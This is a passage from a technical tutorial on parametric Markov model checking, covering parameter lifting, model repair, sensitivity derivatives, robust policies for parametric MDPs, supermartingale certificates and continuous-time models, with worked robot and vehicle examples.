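| NAND, small | 178 | 2 | 0.5 s | 28% | 358 s |
| NAND, large | 1,697,732 | 2 | 31 min | 0% | 0% |
| Network scheduling | 52 | 8 | 12% | 0% | 32% |

On Herman's protocol with five processes, lifting classified 64% of the parameter space within milliseconds but only another 2% in the rest of the hour, while both solver methods covered at least 99% within 15 seconds. With nine processes, the solvers classified nothing. On the NAND circuit, lifting did better than the solvers, and only lifting could handle the large version. A sensible default is therefore to start with lifting and, if the model is small, use a solver on whatever remains undecided.

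The scheduling model has only 52 states but eight parameters, and none of the methods classified even a third of its parameter space. However, Jansen and colleagues report that lifting covered 80% to 90% of the space in about 100 to 1,000 seconds on three Bayesian networks that also have eight parameters each.

### Why a share of volume is not a probability

The percentage of the parameter space that is safe depends on the chosen ranges, as with the uniform distributions mentioned earlier, so a figure of 98% does not mean a 98% chance that the system is safe. The protocol meets its guarantee on 6.9% of the space if both reliabilities range from 0 to 1, but on 73% if they range from 0.7 to 1.

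The share also depends on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. A range of failure rates from one in a million to one in a hundred lies almost entirely above one in ten thousand on a linear scale, but only half of it does on a logarithmic scale. Calculating a probability requires a distribution over the parameter values, as in the scenario approach.

The size of the unknown region can also be misleading, particularly when there are many parameters. In eight dimensions, a box that spans three quarters of every parameter's range fills only about 10% of the volume (0.75⁸). A partition that covers 90% of the space could therefore leave nearly all of that box undecided. The most important facts are whether the nominal values lie in a safe box and how far they are from its edge, and the coverage percentage doesn't show either of these.

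### Repairing a model that fails

Model repair applies when the nominal values already violate the guarantee. The task is then to find changes to the transition probabilities that make the model satisfy it. For example, a robot with a collision probability of c = 0.0012 per minute and m = 0.9 has a 1.2% collision risk per trip, which violates its guarantee. Reducing c to 0.001 would repair the model, as would reducing m to 0.88 by shortening the trip.

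One combination of parameter values that satisfies the guarantee is enough, so the searches described above can be used with the aim reversed. The result is only a target for the engineers, and changing one parameter may change another. For example, a robot that drives faster to shorten its trips may well collide more often per minute.

Minimal-change tuning asks for the repair that is closest to the original values. Salmani and Katoen (2023), in *Finding an ε-Close Minimal Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, solve this problem with parameter lifting. Their example is a network for COVID-19 tests, in which a person who tests positive on both an antigen test and a PCR test is nevertheless uninfected with probability 0.0111. The aim is to reduce this to 0.009. The antigen test detects an infection with symptoms with probability p = 0.72, and the PCR test detects any infection with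 probability q = 0.95. The probability in question is

361 / (34,900 · p · q + 8,758 · q + 361).

The method starts with a small search box around the original values and uses lifting to look for boxes within it that satisfy the requirement. If it finds none, it doubles the search box and tries again. To find the nearest point in each satisfying box, it keeps every parameter whose original value lies within the box's range and moves the others to the nearer end of their range. It then returns the closest of these points to the original values.

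In the example, this gives p = 0.921 and q = 0.975. The distance from the original values is 0.202 (the paper gives its square, 0.0409). A smaller change is possible, since by the formula above p = 0.90 and q = 0.99 also satisfy the requirement, at a distance of 0.184.

The method can miss closer solutions because it stops once it has classified a chosen share of the box, here 99%. The unclassified area tends to lie in a thin strip along the border between satisfying and violating values, which is where the closest solution is. The remaining 1% is therefore a share of area and not the probability that a closer solution exists, although Salmani and Katoen interpret it that way.

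Greater coverage gives better answers, but the running time rises quickly. For the network win95pts with four parameters, the method took 5 seconds at 80% coverage, 31 seconds at 90% and 19 minutes at 95%. The distance it found fell from 0.448 to 0.424 to 0.410. At 99%, it had not finished after 30 minutes. With eight parameters, some runs on another network took about nine minutes to reach 20% coverage. Showing that no repair exists can be much faster, since a single check of the whole space may be enough. In one case with eight parameters, this took two seconds.

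The size of a change depends on how distance is measured. By the ordinary distance, a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 is as large as a rise from 0.5 to 0.51, although the first multiplies the probability by eleven. Salmani and Katoen therefore also support Chan and Darwiche's measure, which compares the ratios between the old and new probabilities. By this measure, making an impossible event possible is an infinitely large change.

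The smallest repair also has practically no margin, because if the requirement fails at the original values, the nearest values that satisfy it lie on the border. In the COVID-19 example, p = 0.90 and q = 0.99 meet the limit of 0.009, but if p turns out to be 0.89, the probability is 0.0091 and the requirement fails again. Anyone who tunes a model for safety should therefore aim for a stricter threshold than the one required, then compute the margin around the new values.

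## Ranking the assumptions by their influence on the result

Finding every single-parameter margin in a model with a thousand parameters takes a thousand separate searches. Partial derivatives are quicker to compute. They measure how fast the result changes when one parameter moves slightly and the others stay the same, which gives a first idea of which assumptions matter most.

### Differentiating the chain's equations

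The robot's collision probability satisfies x = m·x + c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c, and writing x′ for the derivative, gives

x′ = m·x′ + 1, so x′ = 1 / (1 − m) = 10.

With respect to m, the product rule gives

x′ = m·x′ + x, so x′ = x / (1 − m) = 0.08.

Raising c by 0.0001 therefore adds about 0.001 to the collision probability, and raising m by 0.01 adds about 0.0008.

This works without a solution function. In a larger chain, let P(s,t) be the probability of moving from state s to state t, and P′(s,t) its derivative with respect to the chosen parameter. Differentiating the equation for s gives

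x′(s) = Σₜ P(s,t) · x′(t) + Σₜ P′(s,t) · x(t).

An ordinary model check computes the values x(t), so the second sum is a known number. The unknown derivatives then satisfy linear equations with the same coefficients as the original equations. Badings and colleagues solve one linear system for the result and one more for each parameter.

The chain used earlier to explain state elimination shows the calculation with two states. Its equations are p₁ = x·p₂ and p₂ = y·p₁ + (1 − y), and at x = 0.9 and y = 0.5 their solution is p₁ = 0.818 and p₂ = 0.909. Differentiating with respect to y gives

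p₁′ = 0.9 · p₂′,  p₂′ = 0.5 · p₁′ + 0.818 − 1,

and hence p₁′ = −0.298. The same steps for x give 1.653, so a small change in x matters more than five times as much as an equal change in y.

The derivative can also be calculated from the expected number of visits to each state. For each state, this number is multiplied by the rate at which the parameter changes the chance of a collision through a single step from that state, and the products are added up. The robot spends an average of ten steps in the corridor. Raising c shifts probability from "arrived", where the chance of a collision is 0, to "collided", where it is 1, so the derivative with respect to c is 10 × 1 = 10. Raising m shifts probability from "arrived" to "moving", where the chance is 0.008, so the derivative with respect to m is 10 × 0.008 = 0.08.

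*Perturbation Analysis in Verification of Discrete-Time Markov Chains* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2014) gives a matrix formula of this kind. The expected visits are the same for every parameter, so one additional system of equations is enough to find them. Each derivative is then a short sum.

### Finding the k most influential parameters

Badings and colleagues take a different approach when only the k highest derivatives are needed. They give each parameter i a switch zᵢ, which is 1 if the parameter is selected and 0 if not, and require the switches to add up to k. They then combine the equations for all the derivatives into one system, in which zᵢ multiplies the known numbers for parameter i. Because the equations are linear, the solution is the sum of the selected derivatives, and an optimization program finds the switches that maximize this sum.

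Choosing switches zᵢ that must be 0 or 1 is slow when there are many parameters, so each zᵢ is allowed to take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The answer stays the same because moving weight from a parameter with a lower derivative to one with a higher derivative can only increase the sum. An optimal solution therefore has k switches at 1 and the rest at 0.

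"Highest" here means most positive. A reliability that lowers the failure probability has a negative derivative but can be just as important, so the analyst should also run the program for the k lowest derivatives.

### Where to take the next sample

The largest derivative does not always show which parameter to measure next. Badings and colleagues illustrate this with their vehicle, which follows a fixed route over five types of terrain to collect a package and deliver it to a warehouse. When it slips, it stays in place and has to try again. The result is the expected number of steps, which is 25.51 with the estimated slipping probabilities and 21.62 with the true ones.

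| Terrain | True slipping probability | Estimate | Samples | Derivative of expected steps | Change in upper bound per extra sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 12 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 36 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 60 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 22 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

Terrain 4 has the largest derivative. Raising its slipping probability by 0.01 would lengthen the trip by about 0.23 steps. Terrain 3 has a derivative of zero because the route never crosses it.

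But terrain 4 already has 60 samples, while terrain 1 has only 12. The last column accounts for this by using an interval Markov chain in which each slipping probability has a confidence interval and the sample sizes are the parameters. One more sample narrows an interval and so lowers the upper bound on the expected number of steps. A sample on terrain 1 lowers this bound about 40 times as much as one on terrain 4.

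A short formula reproduces these figures. A square with slipping probability v takes 1/(1 − v) steps on average, and the published numbers fit a route with four squares of terrain 1, one of terrain 2, five of terrain 4 and three of terrain 5:

expected steps = 4/(1 − v₁) + 1/(1 − v₂) + 5/(1 − v₄) + 3/(1 − v₅).

The formula also confirms that terrain 1 was the right choice. The estimate is 3.89 steps too high, and terrain 1 accounts for 2.67 of those steps, while terrain 4 accounts for only 0.71.

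Hoeffding's 90% interval for terrain 1 extends 0.353 to either side of the estimate, so the worst slipping probability in the interval is 0.853. The upper bound for the whole trip is then about 55 steps. A thirteenth sample would reduce the half-width to 0.339. This assumes the observed frequency stays at 0.50, as Badings and colleagues do, because nobody knows in advance whether the vehicle will slip on the next try.

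The derivative of an upper bound does not always exist. Suppose the worst case gives two successors of a state their lower limits of 0.3 each and the remaining 0.4 to a third successor, whose upper limit is exactly 0.4. Lowering that limit changes the worst case, but raising it doesn't, so the bound has a different slope on each side of 0.4. The derivative may also be undefined if two successors are equally bad, because the worst case is then not unique. The method detects such cases from the equations it solves.

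### Runtimes and the sampling experiment

For their runtime tests, Badings and colleagues scaled the grid up to 1.28 million states and 10,000 terrain types, with 500 to 1,000 samples per type. In this version, the vehicle moves right or down with equal probability, and slipping on the way down carries it two squares instead of one. The table shows the times in seconds on a desktop computer with 64 GB of memory. The times for derivatives do not include the time for computing the result.

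| Type of chain | States | Parameters | Result | All derivatives | Highest | Ten highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,000 | 921 | 1.9 | 19.9 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary | 80,000 | 1,000 | 25.6 | 613 | 48.9 | 58.2 |
| Ordinary | 80,000 | 9,831 | 25.5 | 5,650 (estimated) | 348 | 1,344 |
| Ordinary | 1,280,000 | 1,000 | 903 | 37,078 (estimated) | 1,550 | 1,617 |
| Interval | 5,000 | 921 | 29.8 | 25.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
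| Interval | 20,000 | 1,000 | 340 | 160 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The two estimated times are extrapolations from ten parameters. For interval chains, finding only the highest derivatives takes little time compared with computing the result, while finding all of them can take nearly as long. Computing the result also limits the size of the model. With 80,000 states, computing the upper bound took more than the permitted hour, so there was no result to differentiate.

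The column for all derivatives assumes that a separate system of equations is solved for each parameter. On ordinary chains, calculating the expected visits once would avoid most of that work, and sorting the derivatives would then give the k highest without a linear program. The table therefore probably overstates the time saved by computing only a few derivatives.

A second experiment tested whether derivatives are a good guide to sampling. It used a grid with 800 states and 100 terrain types and a drone model with 4,179 states and 1,053 parameters. Each parameter began with 100 samples and a 90% Hoeffding interval. In every round, the program chose one parameter and drew 25 more samples for it on the grid, or 250 more for the drone. Badings and colleagues compared four ways of choosing:

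- the parameter whose extra samples would improve the bound fastest, according to its derivative
- the parameter with the widest interval, which here is the one with the fewest samples
- a parameter drawn at random
- a parameter drawn at random with a weight equal to its interval width times the expected visits to its states

The first approached the true result fastest on both models, averaged over ten runs for the grid and five for the drone. The weighted draw also accounts for uncertainty and the number of visits, but not for whether it matters where the system goes next. If a state's successors are equally good, its transition probabilities don't affect the result, even if they are uncertain and the state is visited often.

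The experiment assumes that every parameter can be sampled at will, which may not be possible in practice. The sample sizes also depend on earlier outcomes, so the intervals' stated confidence is no longer reliable. One remedy is to use the derivatives from a pilot test to decide how many samples each parameter needs, then calculate the final intervals from new data only.

### The failure of linear extrapolation

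A derivative gives only a rough estimate of a margin. For the retransmission protocol, the derivative of the failure probability with respect to pK is −0.0503 when both reliabilities are 0.85. The failure probability at that point is 0.0033, so it can rise by 0.0067 before reaching the 1% limit. Dividing 0.0067 by 0.0503 gives an estimate that channel K's reliability can fall by 0.133, to about 0.717.

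But the guarantee already fails at 0.769, as we saw from the true margin, and at 0.717 the failure probability is about 1.8%. The sender gives up only after five failed attempts, so the failure probability grows roughly as the fifth power of the chance that an attempt fails. The slope at 0.769 is −0.122, more than twice as steep as at 0.85.

Including the second derivative gives a limit of 0.763, which is much closer but still on the unsafe side, with a failure probability of 1.07%. Redundant systems often have curves of this shape because they fail only when several things go wrong, and for such curves a linear estimate overstates the margin.

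A derivative of zero can also be misleading. In the previous section's non-monotonic chain, the probability of reaching the target is p + (1 − p)². Its derivative is zero at p = 0.5 because the effects of the parameter's two occurrences cancel at that value. Yet raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the probability from 0.75 to 0.91.

In *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) show how to identify some probabilities that never affect the result. They call two states universally equivalent if the observable behaviour from both is the same for every choice of transition probabilities that adds no new transitions. They prove that if this holds for arbitrarily small changes to the probabilities, it holds for all changes. Their algorithm finds all such pairs in polynomial time and merges them to make the model smaller. It follows that if all the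 successors of a state are universally equivalent, the probabilities of moving to each of them can't affect the result, so nobody needs to measure them.

### Perturbation bounds

A derivative with respect to one parameter measures the effect of changing that parameter alone. Perturbation analysis covers small errors in many transition probabilities at once by finding how much the result can change if the whole model changes by at most δ. Chen and colleagues measure the size of a change in three ways: the largest change to any single transition probability, the largest total change to the probabilities out of any one state, or the total change to all the probabilities. Each uncertain transition has its own parameter, and the changes may not add or remove transitions.

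For small δ, the largest change in the result is approximately κ·δ, where κ is a constant calculated from the derivatives. The value of κ depends on whether δ limits the change in each state or in the whole chain, as the two-state chain above shows. Moving 0.01 of probability from one successor to another counts as a change of 0.02, because one transition loses 0.01 and the other gains 0.01. If this change is allowed in both states, the probability of reaching the target can fall by about 0.0195. If 0.02 is the limit for the whole chain, the probability can fall by about 0.0165, which happens when the entire change is made in the first state.

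These linear bounds have the same weakness as any derivative. *Asymptotic Perturbation Bounds for Probabilistic Model Checking with Empirically Determined Probability Parameters* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2016) also uses them in reverse, to calculate how much the parameters can change before the result no longer meets the requirement. The paper reports that the bounds were accurate in its case studies, which include the NAND circuit. For the protocol, however, this reverse calculation gave the figure of 0.717. Quadratic bounds are more accurate but harder to compute, and they too are approximations.

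Chen and colleagues prove that exact bounds can be computed in polynomial time for the first two definitions, because the worst case can be found separately in each state, as in an interval Markov chain. The problem is hard only when the total change is limited, since a larger change in one state then leaves less for the others. There is therefore little reason to rely on a linear bound as proof of a safety guarantee when the uncertainties are separate.

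### Odds instead of differences

As in model repair, the absolute size of a change can be a poor measure of its importance. Chan and Darwiche (2011) study this problem for Bayesian networks in *When do Numbers Really Matter?* and conclude that changes should be compared by their effect on the odds, p/(1 − p).

In one example, people report that a building is being evacuated, but there is no smoke. The network gives a probability of 0.50 that someone tampered with the alarm, and the expert thinks it should be at least 0.65. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 is enough. This change of 0.016 in the parameter moves the result by 0.15, although the odds of both rise by a factor of about 1.85.

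Chan and Darwiche prove that this is the most that can happen. If the odds of a parameter of a two-valued variable change by a factor r, the odds of any result change by at most the same factor, whatever the network looks like. Their bound on the derivative is

|derivative| ≤ R(1 − R) / (p(1 − p)),

where R is the result and p the parameter. The bound is largest when p is close to 0 or 1 and R is not, so a near-certain assumption behind an uncertain conclusion deserves special attention.

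The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In a second scenario, there is smoke but no report of people leaving, and the expert wants to raise the probability of fire from 0.25 to 0.50. Either reducing the probability of smoke without fire from 0.01 to 0.003 or raising the prior probability of fire from 0.01 to 0.03 would do this. The first change is smaller in absolute terms, but the second is slightly smaller in terms of odds. The program also found three other changes, all implausible, such as raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.80. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012) extends the search to changes in several parameters at once.

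The odds bound also holds for a Markov chain if the parameter occurs in only one state, as p on one transition and 1 − p on another. The odds of the result are then (a·p + b·(1 − p)) / (c·p + d·(1 − p)), where a, b, c and d are not negative, and this ratio can't change by a larger factor than the odds of p. If p occurs in several states, one can apply the bound once for each state.

In the retransmission protocol, pK affects up to ten frames. The odds of failure can rise by a factor of 3.06 before reaching the 1% limit, so the odds of pK can safely fall by a factor of about 1.12, the tenth root of 3.06. The guarantee is therefore proven down to pK = 0.835. This bound is conservative, since the true limit is 0.769, but it requires almost no calculation and, unlike the linear estimate, can't overstate how far pK can safely fall.

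### Which ranking answers which question

The delivery vehicle example shows how much the choice of ranking matters. If the trip may take at most 30 steps on average, the route formula and the 90% Hoeffding intervals give the following figures.

| Terrain | Half-width of interval | Derivative × half-width | Single-parameter margin | Fall in upper bound if fixed at its estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
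| 1 | 0.35 | 5.7 | 0.18 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0 | no limit below 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 2.2 | 0.28 | 4.0 |

A designer can use the raw derivative to find which terrain would be most worth improving if the same small improvement were possible on each. Here that is terrain 4. The derivative doesn't account for how well anyone knows the slipping probabilities, and it changes with the units. If one parameter is a failure rate per hour and another a rate per day, their derivatives aren't comparable.

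Multiplying the derivative for each parameter by the half-width of its interval shows roughly how much that parameter contributes to the uncertainty of the result, and terrain 1 ranks first. This approximation is good only for narrow intervals. For terrain 1, it gives 5.7 steps, but moving the parameter from its estimated value to the upper end of its interval adds 19.3.

Terrain 4 has the smallest single-parameter margin, so it needs the smallest error to break the guarantee on its own. Terrain 1 is the greater concern, though, because the half-width of its interval is about twice its margin. For a safety review, comparing margins with intervals is more useful than either derivative-based ranking because it uses the actual threshold and doesn't assume that the result changes linearly with each parameter.

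Fixing one parameter at its nominal value while the others keep their full ranges shows how much the worst case would improve if a perfect measurement confirmed the estimate. This helps decide which thorough study to fund. Each parameter requires a new worst-case calculation, and the measured value may turn out worse than the estimate. The improvement from fixing several parameters together may also differ from the sum of their separate improvements, because fixing one parameter can change how much another matters.

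The change per extra sample is the better guide for deciding where to take the next few samples. It ranks terrain 5 above terrain 4 because terrain 5 has fewer samples, so each new one narrows its interval faster. Fixing the parameters gives the opposite order because a complete study of terrain 4 would remove more uncertainty.

When a model has thousands of parameters, it is practical to choose a shortlist using derivatives and then calculate the true margins for the parameters on it. The shortlist should also include parameters that occur in several places or have very wide intervals, even if their derivatives are small, because a derivative at the nominal values may be a poor guide to the rest of the range.

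## Models in which the system chooses its actions

The delivery vehicle in the previous section follows a fixed route, so only chance determines how long its trip takes. If the vehicle chose its own route, the model would need actions as well as parameters. A parametric Markov decision process (MDP) has both, with transition probabilities written as expressions in the parameters. Giving each parameter a value produces an ordinary MDP, and fixing a policy as well produces an ordinary Markov chain.

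It matters whether the policy is chosen before or after the parameter values are known. Someone who knows the values can choose a policy to suit them, but a policy chosen beforehand has to work for every value in the range. The statement "the robot can keep its collision risk below 1% throughout the range" could describe either case.

### Policies that know the parameters and policies that don't

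Suppose a system has one attempt at a task. Action A succeeds with probability p and action B with probability 1 − p, where p is either 0.2 or 0.8.

| Policy | Success if p = 0.2 | Success if p = 0.8 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Always B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A or B by a fair coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The better action for the known p | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

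No other random policy has a better worst case than the fair coin. If the system picks A with probability r, it succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.6r when p is 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6r when p is 0.8. The smaller of these probabilities is largest at r = 0.5.

If the requirement is a success probability of at least 70%, each value of p has a policy that meets it, but no single policy meets it for every value. Junges and colleagues use the term angelic satisfaction when every value has a policy that meets the requirement, even if the policy differs from one value to the next. A robust policy meets the requirement for every value. Demonic satisfaction is stronger still, because every policy must meet the requirement for every value.

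Angelic satisfaction is enough if an operator measures p before each run and loads the matching policy. A controller installed before the true values are known has to be robust. Demonic satisfaction is needed when an attacker chooses the actions.

Researchers have used almost the same models to study different problems. *Parameter synthesis* often means finding parameter values for which every policy meets the requirement. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) contrasts this with work on robust MDPs, where the goal is to find a single policy that does well for every possible parameter value.

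### What the standard algorithms prove

For a parametric MDP, the constraint-solver method searches for a violation much as it does for a chain. To refute angelic satisfaction in the example, the solver needs a value of p at which both actions fail the requirement:

p < 0.7 and 1 − p < 0.7.

Neither p = 0.2 nor p = 0.8 satisfies both conditions, which would mean that both actions fail, so angelic satisfaction holds. One failing action is enough to refute demonic satisfaction, so that search joins the conditions with "or" instead of "and", and the solver finds a violation immediately. Neither search looks for a robust policy, which is a single policy that works for every allowed value of p. If p could take any value between 0.2 and 0.8, angelic satisfaction would fail too, because both actions succeed only half the time at p = 0.5.

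Each policy has its own solution function, and a model with 20 states and two actions in each state has more than a million policies. The solver can avoid listing them all by working with the equations for the states.

Parameter lifting, which replaces uncertain values with a choice between the ends of their ranges, scales better. It turns a parametric MDP into a two-player game. The controller chooses an action in each state. The model then moves to an extra state, where the second player, often called nature, sets each of that action's parameters to the lower or upper end of its range. Chance determines the next state, and the controller chooses again.

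For demonic satisfaction, both players try to cause a failure, so they act as one player and the game reduces to an MDP. For angelic satisfaction, the players have opposing aims, and a version of the usual iterative method solves the game.

Suppose the warehouse robot's collision probability per minute is between 0.0005 and 0.0015 at normal speed and between 0.0002 and 0.0004 at low speed. The probability that it is still moving after a minute is fixed at 0.9 at normal speed and 0.95 at low speed. Nature picks the upper end of the collision range at both speeds, so the collision risk per trip is 0.0015 / 0.1 = 1.5% at normal speed and 0.0004 / 0.05 = 0.8% at low speed. With a threshold of 1%, demonic satisfaction fails because the risk at normal speed is too high, but the controller wins the game by always driving slowly.

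That policy is robust because it was chosen without knowing nature's moves. Junges and colleagues point out that the game always computes a robust policy, although they aim to prove only angelic satisfaction. A successful check therefore proves more than angelic satisfaction requires.

Splitting the region loses this advantage. In the two-action example, a check at p = 0.2 succeeds with B and a check at p = 0.8 succeeds with A, but no single policy passes both. Unlike proofs for a Markov chain, robust policies for separate boxes do not combine into one for the whole region. Anyone who needs a robust policy therefore has to verify the same policy in every box.

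The game can also miss a robust policy. Nature sets p after seeing the action, so it chooses p = 0.2 for A and p = 0.8 for B. The controller can therefore guarantee only 0.2 in the game, even by tossing a coin to choose the action, although the coin toss guarantees 0.5 in the original model. As with chains, this happens because lifting gives each occurrence of p its own copy.

### Why robust policies are hard to find

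For a fixed number of parameters, checking one given policy takes polynomial time, because the policy turns the model into a chain. Deciding whether a robust policy exists is harder. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) proves that this problem is NP-complete for strict thresholds and remains NP-hard with one parameter and no loops. This result covers only policies that always take the same action in the same state.

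Policies that use neither randomness nor memory are enough to achieve the best result in an ordinary MDP without a deadline, but they are not always enough for the best robust result. Randomness can help, as in the coin toss example. Memory can help too, because a system that remembers what happened can learn about the parameters.

Suppose the system may try action A as often as it likes before the attempt that counts, and returns to the same state after each trial. A policy without memory cannot use the outcomes, so it still guarantees at most 0.5. With one trial, the system can choose A if the trial succeeded and B if it failed, which raises the guarantee to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Choosing by the majority outcome of three trials raises it to about 0.74, and using five trials raises it to about 0.77. More trials bring the guarantee closer to 0.8, but no finite number of trials reaches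 it.

*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) cites a proof by Raskin and Sankur that the best policy for several possible environments can require infinite memory. It also reports that such policies, when tuned to a sample of parameter values, do worse on new values. Schnitzer and colleagues search only for memoryless policies because policies with memory can take a lot of computation to learn and evaluate. Learning from trials works only if p stays the same, while a policy that wins the lifted game is safe even if the parameters change within their ranges.

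A compromise is to prepare a few policies in advance and choose among them during operation. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an actuator with an unknown slip level p between 0 and 1. The controller chooses one of nine calibrations c, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/8, and succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². Its regret is how far this probability falls below the best that any of the nine could achieve at the true p.

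| Calibrations prepared | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/16 |
| 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | 1/64 |

To build such a portfolio, their method divides the parameter region into cells, computes a policy for each and tests every policy in every cell. It then groups policies with similar regrets until the portfolio is small enough. During operation, a standard selection rule balances trying out policies against using the one that has done best so far.

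The regret figures assume that the system already uses the best policy in the portfolio, so they don't cover failures that occur while it is still identifying that policy. Low regret also doesn't guarantee safety. In the two-action example, every policy has zero regret at p = 0.5 but fails half the time. Even checking a given portfolio's regret is, in general, as hard as region verification for Markov chains with any number of parameters.

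### Checking a controller that already exists

If the policy is fixed, nobody has to search for one. Junges, Katoen and colleagues give the rule for substituting a memoryless policy into the model. The probability of moving from state s to state t becomes

P(s,t) = Σₐ σ(s,a) · P(s,a,t),

where σ(s,a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in s, and P(s,a,t) is the probability that this action leads to t. The result is a parametric Markov chain, so solution functions, region verification, margins and derivatives all apply unchanged.

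For the warehouse robot, suppose a trained controller drives at normal speed in half of all minutes, chosen at random, and slowly in the rest. The robot is still moving after a minute with probability 0.925. With c for the collision probability at normal speed and 0.0003 at low speed, its risk per trip is

(0.5c + 0.00015) / 0.075.

This is 0.73% at the nominal c = 0.0008 and reaches 1% at c = 0.0012. The margin for c is therefore 0.0004, twice as large as for a robot that always drives at normal speed.

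Fixing the policy can also make lifting more accurate. If a fair coin chooses the action in the two-action example, the probability of success becomes 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p). Both occurrences of p are on the same transition, so the lifted bound is 0.5 instead of the game's 0.2.

This is the right check for a trained controller, such as a neural network. The analyst runs the controller in every state of the model and records its action, or the probability of each action. If the controller has memory, each state must also include the contents of that memory, which can make the chain much larger. A controller that continues to learn after deployment is not a fixed policy unless the model includes the learning.

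Fixing the trained controller's policy may leave other choices open, such as those of an attacker. The model is then still a parametric MDP, and the requirement must hold however those choices are made (demonic satisfaction). Lifting can check this with an ordinary MDP. Demonic satisfaction for the original model would guarantee the requirement for the trained controller too, but it often fails because it also covers policies that no sensible controller would follow.

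### Certificates for continuous states

The methods so far require a finite number of states, but positions, speeds and temperatures vary continuously. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) prove guarantees for models with continuous states without dividing the states into a grid. They search for a supermartingale, a function V that assigns a number to each state and does not rise on average from one step to the next.

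For a guarantee that the system stays safe with probability at least 99%, V must meet four conditions:

- It is never negative.
- It is at most 1 in every initial state.
- It is at least 100 in every unsafe state.
- Wherever it is at most 100, its average value after the next step is no higher than its present value.

A gambler who starts with one coin, can't go into debt and never gets favourable odds has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 coins. By the same reasoning, there is at most a 1% chance that V ever reaches 100 and the system becomes unsafe.

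A similar certificate proves that the system reaches a target. To show a probability of at least 90%, V must fall on average by at least some fixed amount in every state outside the target where V is at most 10. V can't keep falling forever because it can't go below zero, so either the system reaches the target or V rises to 10. The probability that V rises to 10 is at most 10%.

Mallik and Žikelić add the parameters to the state, so that each enlarged state (s, u) consists of an original state s and parameter values u, which stay fixed during a run. This construction, which they call parameter flattening, turns the parametric MDP into an ordinary one with more dimensions. A policy in the enlarged model can depend on u, so their certificates that a suitable policy exists prove angelic satisfaction. The policy they find is robust only if its formula doesn't contain u.

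The search starts with three polynomials with unknown coefficients, one each for V, the policy and an invariant, which is a set of states that the system never leaves. Substituting these polynomials into the conditions gives constraints on the coefficients, and an SMT solver tries to find values that satisfy them.

Their test system is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and has to reach 90 with probability at least 90%. Each step changes the position by

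a + u₁ + u₂ · X,

where the policy chooses a between 0 and 0.6, and X is a random number between −0.75 and 0.25. For u₁ between 0.25 and 0.5 and u₂ = 1, the program found the policy a = 0.6 and the function V = 0.5u₁ − 3.5 · 10⁻¹⁴ · s. V starts below 1, stays positive and falls slightly on average because the walk moves forward. Since the policy is the same for all u₁, it is robust. This is an easy case, as every step is at least 0.1 forward and the walk must reach 90 within 880 steps.

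Such certificates are easy to check by hand, and another example in the paper contains an error. The paper states that when u₁ is between −0.25 and −0.125 and u₂ = 1, every policy keeps the walk at or below 90 with probability at least 10%. But under the policy of always choosing a = 0.6, the walk moves forward by at least 0.1 on average and nearly always passes 90. The printed V rises on average under this policy, so it is not a valid certificate.

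The program divides the parameter region into boxes and tries to prove for each box either that some policy reaches the target with probability at least 90%, or that every policy misses it with probability at least 10%. It halves any box for which it can prove neither. With both parameters uncertain, it classified 87.5% of the region in 177 seconds using the solver MathSAT5, though only 65 of the 530 solver calls produced a proof. With Z3, it reached 60% but not 70% within 15 minutes. On one of the two versions with a single uncertain parameter, it did not reach 87.5% with either solver.

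All three benchmarks are versions of the same one-dimensional walk, so they give little evidence about how well the method works on robots with a dozen continuous variables. The method also requires polynomial dynamics. A failed search is inconclusive, because a certificate may exist that doesn't fit the chosen form.

### Models in continuous time

In a Markov chain, time passes in equal steps, but a component that fails at a rate of twice a year can fail at any moment, and a guarantee may cover only the first month. A Markov automaton models such systems using states in which the system waits for a random time before moving on and states in which it immediately chooses an action. If the total rate of leaving a waiting state is λ, the system leaves within time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt).

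In *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability*, Van de Glind, Volk and Willemse (2026) allow both rates and probabilities to contain parameters. Their program computes bounds on the probability of reaching a target before a deadline. It divides time into short steps of length δ and allows the system at most one timed move per step. This produces a parametric MDP, which the program analyses with the lifted game.

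Ignoring second moves within a step underestimates the probability of reaching the target by at most

1 − e^(−λt) · (1 + λδ)^(t/δ),

where λ is now the fastest rate in the model and t is the deadline. For small δ, this is about λ²tδ/2. With λ = 10 and t = 1, an error of 0.001 requires about 50,000 steps. Reducing the error to a tenth takes ten times as many steps, and a tenfold increase in the fastest rate takes a hundred times as many.

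The measured times agree with this. In a one-parameter benchmark called erlang, with an error of 0.001, checking a region took 0.12 seconds for rates from 1 to 2 and 12.5 seconds for rates from 19 to 20. Reducing the error to 0.0001 raised the 12.5 seconds to 124.

The transition probabilities now contain exponentials, which lifting can't handle. The program replaces them with polynomials that lie just above or below, using for instance

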